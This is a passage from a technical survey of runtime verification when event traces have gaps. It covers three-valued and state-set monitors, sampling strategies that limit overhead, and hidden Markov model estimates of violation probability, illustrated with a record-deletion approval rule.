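| Small example | 1,086,957 | 452,489 | 2.4× | 39% |
| Temperature | 431,034 | 53,967 | 8× | 2% |
| Shopping cart | 609,756 | 33,278 | 18× | 4% |
| Media player | 1,428,571 | 42,159 | 34× | 156% |

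In the shopping-cart scenario, 5% of the events were missing and the trace had about 10²⁶⁴⁰⁰ completions. The time per event still stayed constant as the trace grew, because the monitor stores only the counts for its states. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of propositions used to encode an event, but ten propositions can distinguish 1,000 events.

### Three truth values instead of sets

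A cheaper approach evaluates the formula directly, without building an automaton. Each proposition is true, false or unknown, and a lost event makes all its propositions unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic defines the connectives. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. "And" and "or" follow this table, in which the order of p and q does not matter:

| p | q | p ∧ q | p ∨ q |
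|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

To apply the tables to the deletion rule, write it as a condition on the current event and the rest of the trace. The rule holds at a position if

approve ∨ (¬delete ∧ the rule holds at the next position).

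If the record is "gap of one event, *delete*", the rule is false at the *delete*. At the gap, the formula becomes unknown ∨ (unknown ∧ false), which is unknown. If the record is "*delete*, gap of one event", the formula at the *delete* is false ∨ (false ∧ unknown), which is false. Both results match those of the state-set monitor.

The two methods differ on formulas such as p ∨ ¬p. If p is unknown, so is ¬p, and Kleene's tables give "unknown" for the whole formula because they combine the two values without using the fact that p and ¬p are opposites. A state-set monitor reports "satisfied" because p is either true or false in each completion, and both cases lead to a satisfied state.

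Kleene evaluation is therefore sound but not precise. In exchange, the monitor stores only one value for each part of the formula, while the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

Similar problems arise when events exclude each other. If a damaged entry could be either *approve* or *delete*, both propositions are unknown, and so is "*approve* or *delete*", although it must be true. In their temperature scenario, Taleb and colleagues used one proposition per degree and an error of ±2 degrees. Treating these propositions as independent unknowns also admits impossible readings, with two temperatures at once or none. On the test trace, the proxy's exact sets gave the verdict "violated", while the independent unknowns gave no definite verdict.

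### Snapshots that lose the order of events

A trace can contain every event but not their full order. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, studied a data recorder for medical devices, proposed by a safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would help investigators find out why a device harmed a patient. The recorder saves a snapshot at the end of each fixed period, called a frame. The snapshot lists the changes to each variable in order but only partly records how changes to different variables interleaved. If x changes once and y three times in a frame, x could have changed before, between or after the changes to y, which gives four possible orders.

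The rules use past-time LTL, whose operators refer to earlier positions. The deletion rule becomes "whenever a *delete* occurs, an *approve* has occurred before". The order of the first *approve* and the first *delete* is clear if they are in different frames, but if they are in the same frame and the snapshot does not show their order, the verdict is "unknown".

For each frame, the monitor tries every possible order. It then stores one truth value for each part of the formula and starts the next frame from these values. Its definite verdicts are sound, but because it combines parts of the formula with Kleene's tables, it can output "unknown" even when every order gives the same verdict. For example, if φ holds in exactly the orders where ψ fails, "φ or ψ" is true in every order, but the monitor outputs "unknown". Wang and colleagues suggest storing the set of orders in which each part holds,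 which would fix this.

The experiment used 625 random formulas, built from 25 common patterns, on 40 random traces of 20 frames. Of the 25,000 final verdicts, 15.61% were "unknown". In 51% of the runs where an "unknown" appeared, the verdict stayed "unknown" from some point to the end. The experiment took just under seven hours on a desktop computer, and 97.7% of that time went to checking the possible orders, whose number grows exponentially with the number of changes in a frame.

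### Gaps in streams of values

Some monitors compute quantities, such as a running total or an average load, instead of a verdict. TeSSLa is a language for writing such monitors, and its programs build output streams from input streams of timestamped events. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues) extends TeSSLa to streams with gaps. The method requires the start and end of each gap, but not the number of events missing from it. It also requires the range of each imprecise value.

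An *abstract event stream* marks each time as having no event, having an event whose value may be imprecise, or falling in a gap where anything may have happened. Each TeSSLa operator has a counterpart that processes these streams. Suppose a monitor adds up all values since the last reset. After a gap in the values, the total is unknown until the next reset sets it to zero, and the monitor is then exact again.

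The results are sound, and each operator on its own preserves as much information as an abstract stream can express. Combining operators can still lose information, for much the same reason as with Kleene's tables. For example, one operator replaces values with timestamps, and another retrieves the most recent value. If a gap intervenes when the two are combined, the second operator returns "any value" because it does not use the fact that timestamps only increase. Leucker and colleagues therefore add a combined operator that returns an interval containing the timestamp.

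Four of the eight example specifications lost no accuracy compared with the best possible results. The four that lost accuracy included a complex timing pattern and a queue of unlimited length. The comparison covered only short traces with a few momentary gaps, because computing the best possible result requires checking every completion. The extended operators typically increase the amount of computation by a constant factor. The experiments measured computation by the length of the longest chain of operators, not by running time.

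A symbolic monitor can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping unknown inputs as variables, so that p and ¬p remain linked. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* encodes the specification as a formula that the monitor re-solves as observations arrive. Adding assumptions about the system to the formula can make the verdicts more precise. Leucker and colleagues had considered a symbolic representation but chose abstraction because the formulas can grow with every event, making long traces too computationally demanding to monitor.

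## Sampling events to limit the cost of monitoring

Some gaps in a trace are deliberate. Monitoring takes processor time, and when the delay becomes unacceptable, engineers switch the monitor off for some of the events. The delay can be large. Bond, Coons and McKinley (2010), in *PACER*, report that sound and precise detectors of data races slow programs by a factor of eight or more. (A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.)

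If a program takes R seconds alone and R + M seconds with a monitor, the overhead is M/R. A program that slows from 10 to 12 seconds therefore has an overhead of 20%. Processor time and waiting time can give different figures. Arnold, Vechev and Yahav (2008), in *QVM*, describe two threads that run in parallel for one second each. If monitoring adds 0.2 seconds to one of them, total processor time grows by 10%, but the user waits 20% longer.

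Some ways of reducing monitoring overhead leave the trace complete. *An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024) found that 36.74% of monitoring time went to test code or libraries, and that inserting the monitoring code before the run instead of during it greatly reduced the overhead for many projects. If these measures are not enough, the monitor has to skip some events. The table lists four ways to do this and the errors each can cause under the deletion rule if the monitor treats the trace it receives as complete.

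| Design | What the monitor skips | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | Single events | False alarms and missed violations |
| Whole objects | Every event of the objects not chosen | Missed violations |
| Overhead controller | Stretches of the run | False alarms and missed violations |
| Readings at fixed intervals | Nothing relevant, if the interval is short enough | None |

### Dropping single events

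Suppose a monitor keeps each event independently with probability p. (In the earlier formula for mined rules, p was the probability of loss.) If detecting a violation requires k particular events, the monitor catches it with probability pᵏ. For the Java rule about iterators, k = 3, since the monitor needs the creation of the iterator, the update of the collection and the fetch. At p = 0.1, it catches 0.1³ = 0.1% of these violations. If it instead keeps or drops all three events together, it catches 10% at the same sampling rate.

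A violation that occurs repeatedly gives the monitor more chances. If it catches each occurrence independently with probability q, it catches at least one of n occurrences with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Occurrences | Events sampled separately (q = 0.1%) | Events sampled together (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.997% |
| 2,302 | 90% | almost 100% |

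False alarms are a bigger problem than missed violations. Random sampling can't cause them for the iterator rule, because the three events prove the violation whatever else happened, but it can for the deletion rule. Take 10,000 runs with one *delete* each, of which 9,900 have one earlier *approve* and 100 have none. At p = 0.1, the monitor raises on average 10 correct alarms. It also raises a false alarm whenever it keeps the *delete* and drops the *approve*. This happens in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the 9,900 approved runs, which gives 891 false alarms on average, so only about 1% of the alarms are correct. Keeping 10% of the runs in full also gives 10 correct alarms on average, with no false ones.

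Random sampling works well for checks that need only one observation, such as assertions, which test whether a condition holds at a certain point in the program. Skipping an assertion can miss a failure but can't cause a false alarm. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, Liblit, Aiken and colleagues use sampling to spread the overhead of assertions over many users. Many runs can make up for a very low sampling rate. If a failure occurs once in 100 runs and the program performs the relevant check with probability 1/1,000 in each run, it takes about 230,000 runs to have a 90% chance of catching the failure. That many runs is impractical for a test team but easy to get from a program with a million daily users.

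Detecting a data race requires observing both accesses, so sampling accesses independently at 3% would catch only 0.09% of races. Bond and colleagues designed PACER to detect races in proportion to the sampling rate rather than to its square. Once PACER has sampled the first access, it keeps looking for the second even outside the sampling period.

### Following whole objects

QVM is a modified Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. It checks rules about single objects, for example that a program closes each file stream it has opened. Random event sampling would report a leak whenever it kept the opening of a stream and dropped the closing. Arnold and colleagues therefore sample objects:

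1. When the program creates an object, QVM decides whether to track it and records the decision in one bit of the object's header.
2. At each later call on an object, a short check reads that bit.
3. The monitor receives every event of a tracked object and no events of the others.

Since a tracked object has a complete trace, sampling causes no false alarms, and the monitor misses only the violations of untracked objects. The exception is a single long-lived object that receives most of the calls. Tracking it can exceed the budget, and QVM then stops tracking it partway through its life. The monitor may have to discard that object because its trace is no longer complete.

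QVM keeps a separate sampling rate for each place in the code that creates objects. It lowers the rate at places that create many objects and continues to track every object from places that create few, where bugs are more likely to have escaped testing. With an overhead budget of 5%, it tracked at least one object from nearly every place. A single rate for the whole program missed a significant share of these places in at least half the benchmarks.

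Checking every object slowed the benchmark programs by up to about ten times, while the bit checks alone cost at most 2.5%. With budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the measured overhead was generally close to the target. The share of relevant objects that QVM could track varied widely:

| Program | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| javac | 4% | 9% | 31% | 49% |
| eclipse | 12% | 28% | 44% | 67% |
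| jess | 85% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| luindex | 79% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Full checking of javac adds about 970% overhead, but roughly a tenth of that overhead is enough to track half the objects, because a small number of objects cause much of it. The share of objects tracked equals the detection rate only if a violation is equally likely in every object. A leak in rarely executed code is more likely than that to be detected, and a leak in frequently executed code is less likely.

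In everyday use of 13 applications, QVM found 82 places in the code that created leaking objects. The researchers did not measure how many leaks it missed. They also had to exclude some false reports, such as those about streams that only wrap another stream and don't need to be closed themselves. The rule behind these reports was too strict, so complete monitoring would have produced them too.

If the deletion rule requires a separate approval for each record, the monitor can treat records as the objects to sample. It follows all events of one record in ten and ignores the other records. This fails if one approval covers many records, because that approval belongs to the trace of each of them. The monitor must then keep every approval and sample only the deletions.

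### Holding the overhead at a target

With a fixed sampling rate, monitoring overhead varies with the program's workload. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues instead use a feedback controller that measures the time spent on monitoring and switches the monitor off and on to hold the overhead at a user-set target.

At each function call, the global controller compares monitoring's share of the total running time so far, M/(R + M), with the target share. If monitoring's share is above the target, the program runs a copy of the function without monitoring code. This method takes little computation, but it can miss rare events that happen during busy periods.

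Their cascade controller gives each source of events, such as a function or a block of memory, its own controller. Suppose that an event arrives t milliseconds after monitoring was last switched on and takes c milliseconds to process. If the target share is m, the controller then switches monitoring off for

d = c/m − (t + c)

milliseconds, or not at all if this is negative. With t = 2, c = 1 and m = 10%, the pause is 10 − 3 = 7 milliseconds. The whole cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, of which monitoring takes one. A second level of control periodically shifts unused time from quiet sources to busy ones.

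Huang and colleagues tested both controllers on a tool that records the smallest and largest value of each integer variable. With the compression program bzip2, the global controller kept overhead near targets from 10% to 140%, and the cascade controller did so from 10% to 100%. Even with a target of zero, the overhead was 4%. At a target of 10%, the measured ranges typically covered at least 90% of the true ranges. The two controllers had similar average accuracy, but the global controller had zero accuracy on variables with 10 to 100 updates because it recorded at most one update for each. It was more accurate than the cascade controller on variables with more than a million updates.

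The pauses can cause false alarms for some properties but not others. A missed update can only make a variable's measured range too small, so a value above a permitted maximum still proves a violation. But a second tool looks for memory that the program has not used for a long time, and a missed access could make active memory look idle. Switching off monitoring for whole functions would therefore cause false alarms. Instead, the tool switches monitoring on and off separately for each block of memory, and reports a block as idle only if it was monitored without interruption for the entire period.

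The deletion rule has the same weakness. However, the monitor can record when it was off, so that each pause is a marked gap. The state-set method from the previous section then gives sound verdicts, though often only "unknown".

In *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues reduce this uncertainty with a "peek", a quick look at part of the program's state after a gap. For a rule about locks, the monitor checks whether the thread currently holds the lock. Under the deletion rule, it could check whether an approval is on file. If none is, and approvals are never withdrawn, the only possible states are "start" and "breached". A *delete* then leads to "breached" from both, so the verdict is "violated" instead of "unknown". If an approval is on file, the monitor still can't tell whether a deletion preceded it. Kalajdzic and colleagues also estimate what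 happened in the gap with a hidden Markov model, although exact estimation often required over ten times as much computation as monitoring the events.

### Reading the state at fixed intervals

A monitor can also ignore events and read the program's variables at regular intervals. This helps in real-time systems because engineers can plan for regular interruptions, whereas events may arrive in bursts. But several changes may occur between two readings. If a program sets the variable *approved* and then the variable *deleted* before the next reading, the monitor finds both set and can't determine which was set first.

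Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, compute the longest interval that avoids this. They use the program's control-flow graph, whose vertices are blocks of instructions and whose arrows show which block can follow which. Each arrow carries the shortest time in which the first block can run. The computation then has three steps:

1. Put every instruction that changes a monitored variable in a vertex of its own, called a critical vertex.
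2. Remove the other vertices except for the program's start and end. Join the arrows into and out of each removed vertex and add their times. If two arrows connect the same vertices, keep the shorter.
3. Take the smallest time on any arrow that leaves a critical vertex.

At most one relevant change can then occur between readings. If the program takes longer than the shortest times, the changes are further apart. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that for LTL formulas without the operator X, the verdict on the readings is the same as the verdict on the full trace. The exception for X is consistent with the earlier results on stutter, because a monitor that reads an unchanged state twice receives a repeated entry. The proof also assumes that the monitor finishes each reading and check within the interval.

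The safe interval is often very short. Suppose a program changes x three times, with one time unit between the first two changes and four between the last two. The safe interval is then one unit. If the program saves the second value in a buffer, the monitor can collect it at the next reading, and only the first and third changes restrict the interval. They are 1 + 4 = 5 units apart, so the monitor can read one-fifth as often, but detection is slower.

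Finding the fewest instructions to buffer for a desired interval is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A standard optimisation program still took only 56 seconds on average for the benchmarks. Loops are harder because the compiler may not know how many values the buffer must hold. The researchers estimated the limits for loops from trial runs, so a loop that runs longer than any in those trials could overflow the buffer and void the guarantee.

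They tested the method on 15 small real-time programs, measuring the overhead of extracting the data but not of checking properties. Without a buffer, many readings yielded no new data, and the program minver took 1.33 times as long as with a monitor that responded to each event. Buffering eliminated all the redundant readings when the sampling interval was 50 or 100 times longer. For lms, a buffer of 5,088 bits allowed an interval 100 times longer and cut the running time by 57%. Three programs ran faster with sampling than with the event-driven monitor, but for some others the overhead of reading the buffer exceeded the time saved.

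A physical signal can change at any time, not only when an instruction executes, so the monitor needs another way to bound it between readings. A maximum rate of change is enough for a rule about a threshold. If two readings a and b are T seconds apart and the signal changes by at most L per second, it cannot have risen above (a + b + LT)/2 in between. For example, suppose a temperature must stay below 100 degrees, and two readings one second apart are 97 and 98. If the maximum rate is 2 degrees per second, the bound is 98.5, so the temperature stayed below 100. If the maximum rate is 10 degrees per second, the bound is 102.5 and the verdict is "unknown". A model of the system can supply tighter bounds.

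### Keeping or dropping distributed traces

Large online services sample whole requests. A request may pass through dozens of services that each record their own steps, and a tracing system such as the open-source OpenTelemetry joins these records into one trace. Engineers can make the decision to keep a trace either when the request starts or when it ends.

With head sampling, the first service to handle a request decides whether to record its trace and passes that decision along with the request. All the services then keep or drop the same traces, so a 10% rate catches 10% of the violations that a single trace can show, however many events each violation involves. The services also avoid the work of recording the other 90% of traces. But the first service decides before anyone knows whether the request will fail or delete something, so traces of rare problems are no more likely to be kept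 than traces of routine traffic.

With tail sampling, a collector holds all the records of a request until the request appears complete or a waiting time ends. It can then keep every trace that contains an error or a *delete*, plus a small random share of the rest. If each deletion and its approval belong to the same request, this catches every violation of the deletion rule while using a fraction of the storage. But it barely reduces the monitoring overhead, because the services must still record and send everything. The collector also needs memory for unfinished traces, and a record that arrives after the decision may be missing from the stored trace.

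Both methods can cause false alarms when a property spans several requests. If someone approves a deletion on Monday and the system carries it out on Tuesday, the two events will usually be in different traces. A tail sampler that keeps every trace with a *delete* may discard Monday's trace, and the deletion will then look unapproved in the stored data. Keeping every trace with an approval as well solves this problem.

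## Estimating the probability of a violation with hidden Markov models

When the compatible traces lead to different verdicts, a sound monitor must output "unknown", even if one explanation of a gap is far more likely than the others. For example, in the trace *other*, gap of one event, *delete*, the missing event was probably an *approve* if approvals usually precede deletions in this system. A monitor can use this only if it has a model of the system's usual behaviour.

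*Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems* (Wilcox and Williams, 2010) combined a hidden Markov model with an automaton for the requirement, so that a monitor could track hardware that degrades over time. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to traces with gaps.

### The forward algorithm

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a system that moves at random between states and emits one event in each. An observer sees the events but not the states. The model consists of three sets of probabilities:

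- π(j), the probability that the system starts in state j;
- a(i, j), the probability that it moves from state i to state j;
- b(j, v), the probability that it emits event v in state j.

For the deletion rule, a small invented model is enough. The system starts in "working".

| State | Events | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| working | *other* 98%, *delete* 2% | working 80%, approving 20% |
| approving | *approve* 100% | clean-up 100% |
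| clean-up | *delete* 50%, *other* 50% | clean-up 100% |

The forward algorithm estimates the current state from the events so far. Let αₜ(j) be the probability that the system emits the first t observed events O₁, …, Oₜ and is in state j when it emits the last of them. Then:

α₁(j) = π(j) · b(j, O₁)

αₜ₊₁(j) = b(j, Oₜ₊₁) · Σᵢ αₜ(i) · a(i, j)

The sum covers every way of reaching state j, and the factor in front of it is larger for states in which the new event is more likely. Dividing αₜ(j) by the total over all states gives the probability of state j. With N states, processing each event takes about N² multiplications.

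Engineers rarely write these probabilities by hand. The Baum–Welch algorithm learns them from complete traces, once the user has chosen the number of states.

### Adding the monitor and the gaps

Stoller and colleagues run the HMM and the monitor together. Let αₜ(j, n) be the probability of the first t observations together with HMM state j and monitor state n. The monitor is deterministic, so an observed event v moves it from state m to a fixed state δ(m, v). The update becomes:

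αₜ₊₁(j, n) = b(j, Oₜ₊₁) · Σ αₜ(i, m) · a(i, j),

where the sum runs over all i and over every m with δ(m, Oₜ₊₁) = n.

In a gap, the monitor has no event to process, so the HMM supplies the possible events and their probabilities. If the HMM is in state j, the missing event moves the monitor from m to n with probability

p(j, m, n) = Σ b(j, v), over all events v with δ(m, v) = n.

One missing event therefore takes the pair (i, m) to (j, n) with probability a(i, j) · p(j, m, n). Applying this step ℓ times gives g(ℓ; i, m, j, n), the effect of ℓ missing events. If the gap has length ℓ with probability L(ℓ), the update is:

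αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σ L(ℓ) · αₜ(i, m) · g(ℓ; i, m, j, n), over all ℓ, i and m.

For ℓ = 0, nothing changes. At the end, the probability of a violation is the total for the monitor's violating states divided by the total for all states.

In the example, the first *other* leaves the system in "working" and the monitor in "start" with certainty. The next two entries change the weights as follows:

| HMM state | Monitor state | After the gap | After *delete* |
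|---|---|---|---|
| working | start | 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0 |
| working | breached | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0128 |
| approving | approved | 0.2 | 0 |
| clean-up | approved | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The probability of a violation is 0.0128/0.1128, or about 11%. Right after the gap, the probability that an approval had occurred was only 20%. Observing the *delete* raised it to 89%, because deletions are far more common in "clean-up" than in "working".

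The result also depends on the assumed length of the gap. If the gap is equally likely to contain one event or none, the same calculation gives 22%, since an empty gap cannot contain an approval.

Stoller and colleagues extend this to unmarked loss by inserting a possible gap at the start of the trace and after every event, where L(0) is the probability that nothing is missing there. The result then depends on a loss rate that the user has to obtain elsewhere.

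Ancona and colleagues extend this estimation to protocols that no finite-state model can describe, such as one where every "push" onto a stack needs a matching "pop". Their probabilistic trace expressions assign a probability to each event the protocol allows at a given point. They define two ways to weight the possible explanations. If only the missing events count, the example trace violates the rule with probability 80%, because the *delete* does not change the weights. If observed events count as well, the result is again 11% after rescaling, and they prove that this version agrees with the forward algorithm. Each missing event needs its own gap symbol, and the number of explanations can grow rapidly with the number of gaps. Ancona and colleagues provide a prototype but no measurements.

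### The Mars rover experiment

Stoller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Mars rover. Each command sent to the rover had to succeed eventually, without failing first. They generated 200 traces, each with 200 commands and an average of 587 events. About half the traces satisfied this requirement. In the others, about 30% of the commands violated it, either because of a reported failure or because no result ever arrived.

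The researchers learned a six-state HMM from half of the traces and used the other half for testing. A simulated overhead controller replaced 47% of the events with gaps. To measure the error, they grouped the traces into bins by the computed probability of satisfaction: 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, with a separate bin for exactly 100%. The inaccuracy is

I = the average, over all non-empty bins, of |share of traces that satisfied the requirement − mean computed probability|.

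The result was 0.0205. Ignoring the gaps and checking the remaining events as if none were missing gave 0.3135, about 15 times as high.

Two idealisations made the monitor's task easier. It was given the length of every gap, which in practice requires a low-overhead counter that runs while monitoring is off. It was also given the command each missing event belonged to, which the researchers looked up in the original trace. A real monitor would have to estimate this, a problem Stoller and colleagues left for future work.

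The measure is also easy to do well on, because it tests whether the probabilities match the observed frequencies but not whether they separate traces that satisfy the property from traces that violate it. A monitor that always reported the overall rate of satisfaction would put all traces into one bin and have an error close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that the probabilities were well calibrated, but not how many violations an operator could find with them.

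### Faster estimates

Exact estimation is slow, and doing it during a run leaves less time for monitoring, which creates more of the gaps it is meant to compensate for. In *Adaptive Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2012) therefore do the calculations in advance. They build a graph whose nodes are probability distributions over pairs of an HMM state and a monitor state, and whose arrows show how each observation changes the distribution. During the run, the monitor only has to follow the arrow for each observation.

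To keep the graph finite, they reuse an existing node if its differences from the new distribution add up to at most ε over all pairs. They argue that each approximation adds at most ε to the total error. But their argument that rescaling the probabilities preserves this bound holds only on average, and an unlikely event can magnify a small error. Suppose a state has a probability of 1%, which the graph rounds to zero. If the next event has a probability of 50% in that state and 0.1% in all others, the correct probability jumps to 83%, while the graph still gives zero.

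The system also uses these estimates to compute the expected number of steps before each monitored object reaches a violation, and it gives more of the overhead budget to objects that seem close to one. Bartocci and colleagues applied this to locking errors in the Linux kernel. However, if the model wrongly predicts that an object is safe, the system will monitor that object less, and its estimates will depend even more on the model.

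Particle filtering, the method of Kalajdzic and colleagues, replaces the exact distribution with a set of random samples called particles. Each particle holds one HMM state and one monitor state:

1. When an event arrives, each particle moves at random to a next state that is consistent with the event. Its weight is multiplied by the probability that the model gave the event.
2. In a gap, each particle draws the missing events at random from the HMM and moves accordingly.
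3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm draws a new set, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones.

The share of the weight in each state is the estimated probability of that state. More particles give a better approximation but take more time. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, compare the three methods, and Kalajdzic and colleagues measured their memory use on a five-state HMM:

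| Method | Memory | Work during the run | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 480 bytes | Matrix calculations | Slow, especially at gaps |
| Precomputed graph | 361,240 bytes | One lookup per observation | Needs all gap-length distributions in advance |
| 150 particles | 3,380 bytes | Random moves for each particle | Can miss unlikely states |

The precomputed graph was always the fastest. With 150 particles, particle filtering was faster than exact estimation when gaps made up 10% to 50% of the trace.

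Kalajdzic and colleagues also report that particle filtering was the most accurate of the three. They compared the estimated probability that a thread held a lock with the truth, which is always 0 or 1, and added up the differences over 100 points. With gaps of two events, the totals were 18.3 for particle filtering and 27.1 for exact estimation. It is surprising that an approximation beat the exact method, but this may be because overconfident estimates can score better on this measure. If the true probability is 70%, a monitor that reports 70% has an average error of 0.42, while one that reports 100% has an average error of 0.3.

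Peeking at the program's state after each gap helped all three methods. The monitor multiplies each state's weight by the probability of the observation in that state and rescales, which eliminates states inconsistent with the peek. The totals fell to 8.2 for particle filtering and 10.7 for exact estimation. A peek is worthwhile only if the program still stores the relevant fact and can read it with little overhead.

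### Choices without known probabilities

An HMM needs a probability for every step, but some choices, such as a human operator's decisions, have no probability that anyone could estimate. A Markov decision process allows both such choices and probabilistic steps. In each state, a rule called a scheduler picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states.

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft that is about to land while a vehicle moves near the runway. A noisy sensor reports the vehicle's position, and nobody knows how its driver will behave. Each state s has a risk r(s), for instance the probability of a collision within a given number of steps. The risk of an observed trace τ is

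R(τ) = max over all schedulers σ of Σ Pr(s | τ, σ) · r(s).

The monitor thus calculates the risk under the worst behaviour that fits the model, which can make the result very pessimistic. Suppose the deletion model leaves open whether the system moves from "working" to "approving". Under a scheduler that never seeks approval, the trace *other*, gap, *delete* has a 100% risk of violating the rule. A deletion is unlikely under this scheduler, but this doesn't lower the risk because the risk is conditional on the trace.

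The forward algorithm does not extend well to these models because different schedulers lead to different distributions, and the monitor has to track a set of them. It can discard any distribution that is a mixture of others, but Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ distributions remain, which is more than a million for 41 states. The monitor also cannot keep only the distributions that look most dangerous, since later observations may make any of the others the most dangerous one.

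Their alternative takes polynomial time:

1. Make one copy of the model's states for each position in the trace.
2. If a state does not match the observation at its position, send the system back to the start.
3. From the last position, move to a "bad" state with probability r(s), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to a "good" state.
4. Compute the highest probability of ever reaching the "bad" state, using linear programming.

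Because the system restarts after every mismatch, only runs that match the whole trace can reach the end. The computed probability is therefore the risk given the trace. However, memory use grows with the length of the trace.

### Verifying a monitor in advance

If the model is an ordinary HMM, engineers can avoid calculating probabilities during the run. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, produce a finite automaton that raises an alarm exactly when the risk exceeds a threshold. One of their examples is a car whose sensor cannot distinguish being on an icy road from having left the road. The risk that the car has left the road is 10% after "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy". For a threshold of 25% and traces of up to three observations, a correct monitor only needs to check whether the last two observations were both "icy".

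Van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether such a monitor is correct for all traces up to a given length is coNP-complete. Confirming an error is easy once someone finds a trace that the monitor misclassifies, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out such traces in every case. Even approximating the highest risk of any trace is hard.

They nevertheless learn correct monitors for many models. A learning algorithm proposes an automaton, a verifier searches for a trace on which the automaton misses an alarm or raises a false one, and the algorithm uses any such trace to improve the automaton. When they replaced the verifier with a test on up to 100,000 sampled traces, the resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

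The verified monitors covered up to 10²² traces, but the traces were short. For a version of the car model with only three states, one check took at most a second for traces of up to 10 observations and 1,246 seconds for up to 25. The guarantee is also relative to the HMM, so a verified monitor reproduces any errors in the model's probabilities.

### Rare and new violations

All HMM estimates assume that the system behaved during the gap as it did in the training traces. This assumption is weakest for the events that matter most. In the deletion model, let d be the probability that the system emits a *delete* while in "working". After *other*, gap, *delete*, the probability of a violation is 0.64d / (0.64d + 0.1):

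| d | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0 |

If the training traces contain no unapproved deletion, a learned model may set d to zero. The monitor then reports that the rule certainly holds, although the state-set monitor would correctly return "unknown". More data reduces this uncertainty only slowly. After 1,000 events in "working" without a deletion, the 95% upper confidence bound on d is still about 0.3%, which corresponds to a violation probability of 1.9%.

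Learned models can contain probabilities far more extreme than their training data justify. In the HMM that Bartocci and colleagues learned from 1,000 traces, one state emits an "unlock" with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁴¹. The experiments above do not test this weakness. In the rover study, violations were common in the simulation that produced both the training and the test traces. Kalajdzic and colleagues measured accuracy on the "lock held" state because the estimated probability of the error state was almost always zero.

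The gap itself may also be a sign of unusual behaviour. If an intruder turns off logging before deleting records, or a crash interrupts both the log and the approval process, the events in the gap will not follow the usual pattern. The standard update does not account for this, because it uses the same probabilities inside a gap as outside it.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data by replacing each transition probability with a range. The monitor reports the highest risk under any HMM within these ranges. If d lies between 0 and 2%, for example, it reports 11% for the deletion trace. As long as the ranges contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than the risk calculated from the true HMM. The calculation takes polynomial time because choosing a value from each range works like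 choosing an action in a Markov decision process.

The ranges start out covering almost everything from 0 to 1 and narrow as data arrives, so they stay wide for situations that rarely occur. To use data efficiently, the learning algorithm finds traces whose lowest and highest possible risks are far apart and collects more samples of similar situations. The ranges would converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but a range learned from limited data may exclude the true value.

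Skurka and colleagues tested the method on models of aircraft landings, robots avoiding each other and the game of snakes and ladders. In a robot model with 1,001 states, monitors based on ordinary HMMs underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, usually slightly, while the interval monitors almost never underestimated it. On a benchmark designed to contain rare but dangerous situations, the ordinary HMM monitors gave low risk estimates for some high-risk traces, while the interval monitors tended to overestimate the risk.

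This caution increases false alarms and computing time. In another robot model, one estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary HMM. On an aircraft model with 10,760 states, every method gave results far from those of the ideal monitor, possibly because violations were so rare.

The ranges also cover only the probabilities, so the user still has to supply the states and possible transitions. When the researchers withheld some variables in the snakes-and-ladders model, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of traces, though for fewer than the ordinary HMM did. A new kind of violation can cause the same problem if it depends on a variable or transition that the model leaves out.

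## Using a model of the system to infer what was not observed

A model that specifies which steps are possible in each state can narrow down what happened in a gap without using probabilities. If the model's assumptions about the system are true, the definite verdicts that follow from them are sound, whereas verdicts inferred with a hidden Markov model can only be likely.

Take the record "gap of one event, *delete*", for which the state-set monitor has to output "unknown". Suppose that the storage service enables *delete* only after an *approve*. The model starts in the state "locked", an *approve* moves it to "unlocked", and a *delete* can occur only in "unlocked". The monitor now tracks pairs of a model state and a monitor state:

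| Entry | Possible pairs afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | (locked, start) |
| gap of one event | (locked, start), (unlocked, approved) |
| *delete* | (unlocked, approved) |

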